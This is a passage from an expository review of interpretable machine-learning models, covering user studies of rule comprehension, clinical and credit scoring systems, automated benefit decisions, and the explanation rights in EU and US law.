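| Extracted rules as an explanation | Limited by fidelity, and reasons may differ even when outputs match | Usually the whole model | None | Moderate | Editing the rules does not change the black box |
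| Extracted rules as a replacement | Exact | Whole model | Often some loss | Moderate, plus separate testing | Direct editing, then retesting |
| Short rules learned from data | Exact | Whole model | Small on some noisy tables, larger on complex patterns | Search can be slow | Direct editing, then retesting |
| Explainable boosting machine | Exact | Whole model | Often very small on tables | Low to moderate | Direct editing, though other features can stand in for deleted ones |
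| Neural recognition with logical rules | Exact from concepts to output if the rules decide, but reasoning shortcuts can make the concepts wrong | Only the steps after recognition | Varies by task | High if people must label concepts or write rules | Users can correct a concept, but leakage can make this unreliable |

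## Whether people understand and use rules

A readable model can improve a decision only if the person using it can follow its rules, notice when they are wrong about a case, and act on that. Researchers have measured understanding, error detection and decision quality separately. People who can follow a model are often no better at catching its mistakes or making decisions with it.

### Working through rules by hand

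The layout of a model affects how well people can use it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables, trees and two kinds of rules on a set of problems. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and preferred them. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with an output for each, like the table of eight surgical patients in the first section. The clinic's model has 24 entries as a table but only three literals as an m-of-n rule, so a form that people find easy may be far from the shortest.

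Tables are not always the best way to present rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reviews an older study in which people followed investment strategies better with trees. It also describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people read unordered rule sets faster and more accurately than ordered rule lists.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. Participants used rule sets about the meals or medicines that suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would alter the recommendation. The table shows the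 estimated effect on the time taken to answer correctly.

| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line in the rule set | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more newly defined concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Defining concepts separately by name instead of writing them out in the rules | +13.0 s | +7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
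| Asking about a changed fact instead of asking for a prediction (rule-length experiment) | +21.0 s | +13.7 s |

New concepts had a significant effect for both recipes and medicines, but repetition had no significant effect for either. The paper's text describes the effects of length as significant only for recipes, but its p-values meet the corrected threshold only for medicines. Whichever is correct, going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds.

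None of these changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and in pilot studies with time limits, people made many more mistakes. In a busy clinic, longer rules might therefore cause errors as well as delays.

The effort of understanding new concepts matters for neuro-symbolic predictors and for programs such as xDNN(ASP), which keep a network's intermediate conditions in the rules. Naming a condition shortens the rules, but the reader has to look up what the name means. A radiologist already knows what "lung opacity" means, so familiar concepts probably take less effort than the invented ones in this experiment.

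### The supposed limit of 50 literals

Soegeng and colleagues cite a conference paper by Lage and colleagues for the 50-literal limit they apply to TT-SPARSE. The experiments described above do not support that limit. The number may come from the largest rule sets tested, which had ten lines with five output terms each, but accuracy did not fall significantly as the rule sets grew to that size. The analysis also estimated a constant effect per extra line, so it could not have revealed a point at which understanding drops sharply.

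Fifty literals is a reasonable target for a developer who wants to keep a model small, but it is a convention, not a measured limit of human understanding. The experiments excluded people who failed the practice questions, which removed many who might have struggled with much shorter rules. Even if the limit were real, it would not transfer to TT-SPARSE, because readers in the experiments looked for the line that applied and read off its output, while a TT-SPARSE user has to find every rule that applies and add up the weights.

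### Why literal counts are a poor guide

A literal count treats "over 60" and "flat ST slope" as equally easy to understand, though most patients would understand only the first. The count also does not reflect the order of the rules. In the clinic's rule list, "if blood pressure is high, predict a complication" has one literal, but to explain why that rule decided patient 3's case, a reader must also check that neither earlier rule applied, which involves four more literals.

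Overlapping rules cause a different problem, because rule sets with the same literal count can take different amounts of work to read. Patient 1 matches all three rules in the clinic's rule set. A reader needs to find only one of them if the rules are joined by "or", but all three if each rule adds points to a score.

How easily people understand a classification tree may depend more on the length of the path to an answer than on the tree's total size. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* surveyed 69 people with 98 questions, and the results support measures based on the depth of the leaves and how many branches lead off the path to them. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most cases need only two tests.

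Even a short path through a decision tree can suggest the wrong reason for a prediction. *No silver bullet* (2023) shows that explanations people read directly from an interpretable model can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. One path in the clinic's tree is "60 or under, smoker, high blood pressure: complication". The tree predicts a complication for smokers with high blood pressure at any age, but a reader could easily conclude that being 60 or under was part of the reason.

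Readers also bring beliefs about the subject, which Lage and colleagues deliberately excluded by making their tasks about aliens. The TT-SPARSE heart model is easy to read, but a cardiologist would find it hard to believe because low cholesterol can raise the predicted risk. That doubt is useful if the pattern comes from missing readings recorded as zero, but if the pattern is real, it could lead the cardiologist to reject a good rule.

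### Readable models compared with black boxes

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. The 168 participants who worked in education used models that predicted which students would fail, and the 168 who worked in real estate used models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, with or without SHAP scores. They had to anticipate the model's output for one case and name the most important feature overall.

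Interpretable models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either task in either field. People best predicted the output of a black box, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they had a decision tree, often choosing the feature it tested first even when another mattered more.

The study is weaker evidence for black boxes than it may seem. All participants saw a ranking of the features' overall importance, so even the black box without SHAP came with an explanation, and that ranking answered the second task. Some participants also misunderstood that task and named the most important feature for the case in front of them rather than overall. Each comparison used 160 single answers per group, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points. The results do show that a tree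 diagram can confuse people who work in the field, even with detailed instructions.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

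The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The table shows the effect of seeing the formula, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics. The second column compares the visible two-feature formula with the other three versions, and the third compares it with the eight-feature black box. The last column compares visible and hidden formulas on the three-bathroom apartment.

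| Experiment | Predicting the model's output | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting its mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 0.9 better | No significant difference | 0.2 worse |
| 2. Prices typical of the US | 1.0 better | No significant difference | 0.3 worse |
| 3. Participants gave their own estimates first | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
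| 4. No warning | Not tested | Not tested | 0.4 worse |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | Not tested | Not tested | No significant difference |

Seeing a short formula made people much better at predicting the model's output, but no more willing to follow the model when that would have helped. On ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done better still by accepting its predictions unchanged. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

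Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers distracted people from the strange layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out the layout. In the third experiment, people had already estimated every price themselves, which may have made them look at each apartment more carefully. The researchers suggest that decision tools should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own judgement first and hide the model's workings until users request them.

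They tested a linear formula on people who do not price property for a living, and they acknowledge that rule lists or expert users might give different results. Their experiments still contradict the common assumption that anyone who can see how a model works will notice when it makes a mistake.

### Making better decisions

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested rules directly. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had it and received advice to take more or less insulin than usual. One group also saw a rule, such as one giving the temperature at which the advice would change. Another saw similar past cases, and a third saw no explanation. Each of the two experiments had 45 participants.

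In the first, people who had seen rules were much better at naming the factor behind the advice. The type of explanation accounted for 41% of the variation in that score. People who had seen rules were not significantly better at predicting the advice in new situations. They felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did, but across all participants this feeling was not significantly related to either measure of understanding.

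In the second experiment, the advice was wrong a third of the time. People who saw rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. The difference in following the advice was only just significant (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one participant who had rarely followed it. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement in decisions. The results suggest that a rule can make bad advice more convincing. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the explanations did not improve decisions because they described single cases and gave no underlying reason for the advice.

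Nor did seeing a model's concepts significantly improve decisions in the larger experiments by Bogani and colleagues, described earlier.

### What clinicians want

Clinicians may prefer feature scores to rules. Those interviewed for *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) favoured scores because they could see the main factors at a glance. They accepted that rules can resemble human reasoning but considered them too cumbersome for rapid decisions. One possible compromise is to add scores to the rules, as *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) does. That paper also groups related features to give less expert users a simpler explanation.

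How scores are presented also matters. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians prescribing blood products before operations rated clinician-friendly explanations higher for trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. In a pilot reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated SHAP's overall charts 4.5 out of 5 and LIME 3.1, and some found LIME too technical for routine use.

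These ratings measure what clinicians like, which is a poor guide to how well they will decide. In a study of 223 dermatologists, also cited in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the system. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of text and visual explanations in clinical decision support, found that people took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both kinds. They spent no more time on cases with wrong explanations, so the errors do not seem to have made them look more closely.

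### Auditors and developers

Rules may still be useful if they help the people who build or inspect a model. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers stressed interpretability, while the clinicians wanted explanations that made medical sense. An extra ten seconds per case is a burden for clinicians on a ward but hardly matters to an auditor with a week to examine one model.

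In the apartment experiments, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms and used that flaw to design the apartments that later misled their participants. They write that finding the flaw in a black box would have been harder. Participants could see the same formula but were busy estimating prices, while the researchers were looking for a way to make the model fail. This is one case, not a controlled test of auditors, but Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree helped a physician in much the same way.

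Auditors often need to know whether a decision would change if one fact about the person were different. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people answered such questions less accurately than they predicted outputs, so an auditor should not rely only on reading the rules. *No silver bullet* points out that a program can efficiently remove unnecessary conditions from explanations of decision trees and rule lists. For the clinic's tree, such a program would drop "60 or under" from the path above and leave smoking and high blood pressure as the reason.

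## Medicine, credit, courts and public services

Most of the readable models that hospitals, lenders and courts use are simple points-based scores. Rudin writes that physicians have developed hundreds of them. Neuro-symbolic systems are still mostly research proposals. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 150 eligible papers on such systems for fields like healthcare and finance, but a paper could qualify by proposing a design that nobody had used.

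### A seizure score for hospital patients

2HELPS2B is a learned score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of having a seizure. Its developers used RiskSLIM, the program for points-based scores described earlier, on more than 5,000 EEG brain-monitoring sessions. The score gives one point for an earlier seizure, one for each of four EEG patterns, and two for a fifth pattern, brief rhythmic bursts.

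| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The score had an AUC of 0.82. Doctors can add up the points by hand and use the total to help decide how long to keep monitoring a patient. But a specialist has to recognise the patterns first, whereas a neuro-symbolic predictor uses a neural network for this step. Relying on a specialist avoids reasoning shortcuts but takes up the specialist's time.

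### NEURON and the neuro-symbolic label

A system can be called neuro-symbolic even if nobody can see how it reaches its predictions. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts which intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It was tested on past records from a Boston hospital, and no clinicians have evaluated it yet.

NEURON starts with 18 facts about each patient, such as age, urine output and blood pressure. It adds information from SNOMED CT, a standard hierarchy of medical terms. A program converts each term's position in the hierarchy into a list of numbers, and NEURON averages these lists into 32 numbers per admission. It also counts how many of the patient's codes fall into each broad medical category. A standard black-box model then makes the prediction. XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, gave the best results.

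| Features given to XGBoost | AUC | Share of deaths predicted | Share of predicted deaths that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 clinical features | 0.73 | 20% | 57% |
| With the 32 numbers | 0.75 | 17% | 57% |
| With the 32 numbers and category counts | 0.77 | 18% | 56% |

With the extra features, the model ranked patients better but missed slightly more deaths at the threshold used. Accuracy stayed at 85%, about what it would be if the model predicted that everyone survives, since 15% of the patients died. A lower threshold would catch more deaths but raise more false alarms.

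Some of the improvement in AUC may also come from target leakage, the fault that inflated results in the heart attack survey. The clinical features come from the first 24 hours of intensive care, but the SNOMED codes cover the whole admission. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at discharge. If these codes were assigned then, they could include complications that developed shortly before a patient died.

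A clinician can read the 18 clinical features and the category counts, but the 32 numbers have no clinical meaning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cannot map these numbers back to features, so they merge them into a single item in the explanations. Nobody can follow the boosted trees as a whole either. NEURON has medical knowledge among its inputs but does not derive its predictions from logical rules, so it is still a black box.

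Its explanations are post-hoc. SHAP scores the features, and a language model turns the scores, the patient's notes and a list of clinical thresholds into prose. Its instructions forbid mentioning SHAP or the model's internal mechanics. A second language model rated the prose at 0.81 out of 1 and a plain SHAP summary at 0.56. Almost all of the difference came from ratings for plausibility, usefulness and making sense of the case. For faithfulness, the prose scored 0.76 and the summary 0.75. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a smaller language model, it sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving two heart drugs when the patient was receiving neither.

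### Scores in credit and courts

Lenders have used points-based scorecards for decades, and in Hoadley's example, described earlier, a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network. A scorecard can still be a black box to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to an Austrian court, the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

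US courts use both secret risk scores, such as COMPAS, and public ones. The Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey's courts have used since 2017, has nine factors with published weights. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined bail decisions. A defendant can check a score for such errors when its weights are published.

Courts have long used readable scores. Publishing a score's rules lets people object to them but does not make them fair. For example, a 1928 score by the criminologist Burgess gave people extra risk points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

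### Automated benefit decisions

Explicit rules have also caused serious harm in public services. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny, 2025) describes MiDAS, a rule-based pattern-matching system that Michigan used without human oversight from 2013 to 2015 to detect unemployment fraud. It falsely accused about 40,000 people and imposed penalties automatically, which a court later ruled violated due process. In Indiana, eligibility software introduced in 2007 treated missing paperwork as "failure to cooperate" and ended benefits for many people before the state cancelled the contract.

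Only people with access to the rules in such systems can read them. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code* says that no US government agency publishes its eligibility code as open source. It recommends "Rules as Code", where a government issues an official version of its rules that computers can apply directly. Outsiders could then check the rules, but a person wrongly accused of fraud would still need someone with the power to reverse the decision.

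### Checking explanations against benefit law

Sunny's own system checks whether the reason an agency gives for a decision is consistent with the law. It covers CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, and works in three steps:

- A language model translates each provision of the state's eligibility manual into a logical rule and stores it with its section number.
- The language model also translates the agency's stated reason into logic, and the system takes the facts of the case from the record of an appeal hearing.
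- A solver tests whether the legal rules, the facts, the reason and the decision can all be true together. If they cannot, it returns a small set of conflicting rules with their section numbers.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. His monthly wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30 totaled $2,678.41. The limit in the test was $2,082, so the solver showed the reason to be consistent with the law. When the researchers changed only the decision, to "eligible", the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

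Sunny tested the system on 43 appeals, covering income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver agreed with the judge in 42 of them. When the applicant was found ineligible, the solver was less reliable at identifying the exact provision the county had cited, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny says it sometimes found the right kind of problem but named a closely related provision.

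Language models had difficulty translating law into logic without detailed guidance. In tests on three provisions, the best model produced a correct rule in 7 of 90 attempts with a minimal prompt and in 85 of 90 with a detailed template. The reference rules that Sunny wrote for these tests probably contain a mistake too. One rule makes an applicant eligible if they are at least 60 or disabled, and another makes an applicant ineligible if they do not live in the county. A 70-year-old who applied in the wrong county would be both eligible and ineligible, so the solver would report a contradiction whatever reason the agency gave.

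A later version of the study used 50 cases and created faulty explanations by reversing each decision, as in the San Diego example. This is an easier test because a notice that says "income above the limit makes this person ineligible" already contradicts the decision "eligible", so the solver could detect the problem without using the law. The 43 appeals are better evidence, although Sunny selected them to cover the main rules rather than at random.

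The system also can't show that the agency's stated reason is the real one. Sunny acknowledges that a black box could reject someone for an unlawful reason and give a lawful one, which the solver would accept. A readable eligibility model would let an auditor check both the real reason and whether it is lawful.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws discussed here requires a readable model. They differ in how closely an explanation must match the way the decision was made.

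Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

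A company cannot always avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A score that a doctor weighs with other evidence may fall outside the rule.

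In 2018, Rudin complained that it was unclear whether the GDPR required explanations to be accurate or faithful to the model. The CJEU settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an Austrian phone contract. It ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. Companies have this duty even when their model is complex.

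The court also ruled that a company cannot meet this requirement merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A model with hundreds of literals would still need a shorter explanation, even if the company published it in full. A rule list with three rules could probably serve as its own explanation if the person understood the terms.

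A company that uses a black box can also comply. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which the company can calculate exactly by running its model again. An extracted rule or a SHAP summary is riskier, because it may cite features the model did not use or leave out ones it did. The judgment does not ban these methods, but the words "actually applied" make an unfaithful explanation hard to defend.

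Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system when a decision involving the system has legal or similarly significant effects. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, describes it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Because the right concerns the decision as a whole, it requires less detail about the model's computation than a readable model would provide, but an explanation that misstated the system's role would hardly be meaningful.

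It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many obligations for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections on classifying high-risk systems and on their main obligations apply to stand-alone systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, but a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

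The postponed date covers credit assessment and law enforcement, National Law Review reports. Medical devices belong to a separate group of regulated products, for which obligations start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, or that they can ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Saying that the applicant "did not reach the required score" is not enough. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or reveal the model.

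Official commentary lets lenders that use a scorecard explain a refusal by citing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for time in their job and 30 for payment history, while the averages are 25 and 35. The applicant is 15 points below average on time in the job and five below on payment history, so time in the job is the first reason. SHAP gives the same gaps for a model that only adds up points, but its estimates for a black box can vary between runs, so the lender might give different main reasons for the same refusal.

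The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance in 2022 and 2023 that these duties also apply to complex algorithms. The duties come from the statute and Regulation B, so they would remain even if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

| Law | Readable model required? | What the person can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No | A faithful, intelligible explanation of how the system used their data | In force |
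| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | No | Accurate main reasons for a refusal | In force |

### Obstacles to adoption

Companies can profit from keeping their models secret. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a free model with three rules. Secrecy also hides mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter. These predictions rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why, although Rudin accepts that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been required to publish its models.

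In the EU, national law can no longer automatically deny a person an explanation because a trade secret is involved. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, explains that the company must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

Companies also argue that people could manipulate a published model. Rudin replies that this usually means the model measures the wrong things. If a credit score rewards people for paying debts on time, those who try to improve their scores also become better borrowers. Rudin's argument works less well for fraud detection. If a bank publishes a rule that flags transfers above $10,000, a criminal can send two transfers of $6,000 and still commit the fraud. A bank could show such rules to an auditor without publishing them.

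Readable models can take more work to build because developers need to choose meaningful features, decide what "readable" means for their users and solve harder search problems. Many organisations have nobody trained to do this. Rudin argues that the work costs less than a bad high-stakes decision and can also improve the data. In her project on New York's electrical grid, interpretable results helped the team correct errors in the data and make better predictions.

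Rules also need maintenance. The normal CalFresh income limit for one person was $1,354 a month from October 2019 to September 2020, and software that kept using that figure afterwards would have made wrong decisions. Organisations interviewed by the Digital Government Hub had trouble finding some states' policy manuals and keeping up with changes, because states update their rules on different schedules. Learned rules can become outdated without any change in the law, for example when a hospital's new x-ray machine produces different images. Readability helps staff find the rule that needs changing, but they have to measure accuracy on recent cases to discover that something is wrong.

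The people who build a model often do not suffer from its mistakes. Rudin gives the example of a prisoner who serves years too long because of an error in a risk score, while the company that sells the score loses nothing. A readable model makes it easier to trace such an error to a typing mistake, a bad rule or an official who ignored the rule's limits, but it does not determine who has to pay compensation. In the Austrian case, the phone company refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the score.

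### Rudin's proposed mandate

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies that sold a black box when such a model existed would be held accountable, and the sale could count as false advertising. To replace lost licence income, a government or foundation could pay developers a lump sum for a model and release it to the public. She thinks the rule could exclude commercial models for predicting reoffending, and possibly some for credit scoring.

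Rudin herself warns that an overly broad mandate could discourage companies from working on useful applications. Regulators would also have to define "interpretable" and decide how small a gap counts as "equally well" for each use. A broad definition of "interpretable" might admit a model with dozens of curves that the affected person cannot follow, while a strict one might exclude accurate models that auditors can read.

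It is also hard to prove that no equally good readable model exists. CORELS can prove this only for a given set of conditions and rule lengths. Outsiders often cannot search for such a model because the company holds the data. A vendor might comply with a mandate when it sold its model and violate it a year later because a university had published a better rule list. The user studies also found that people did not reliably make better decisions or notice more errors when they could see how a model worked. The benefits of a mandate would therefore depend on auditors, courts and developers using their access to the model's workings.

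Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether it was giving up interpretability for ten points of accuracy or for almost none. A company might make its black box look better by comparing it only with a badly tuned decision tree. Regulators would therefore need to require tests of several methods, including a well-tuned additive model and an optimised rule list, and let an independent auditor repeat the comparison. This would be far less burdensome than a ban and would produce the evidence needed to decide where a ban was justified.
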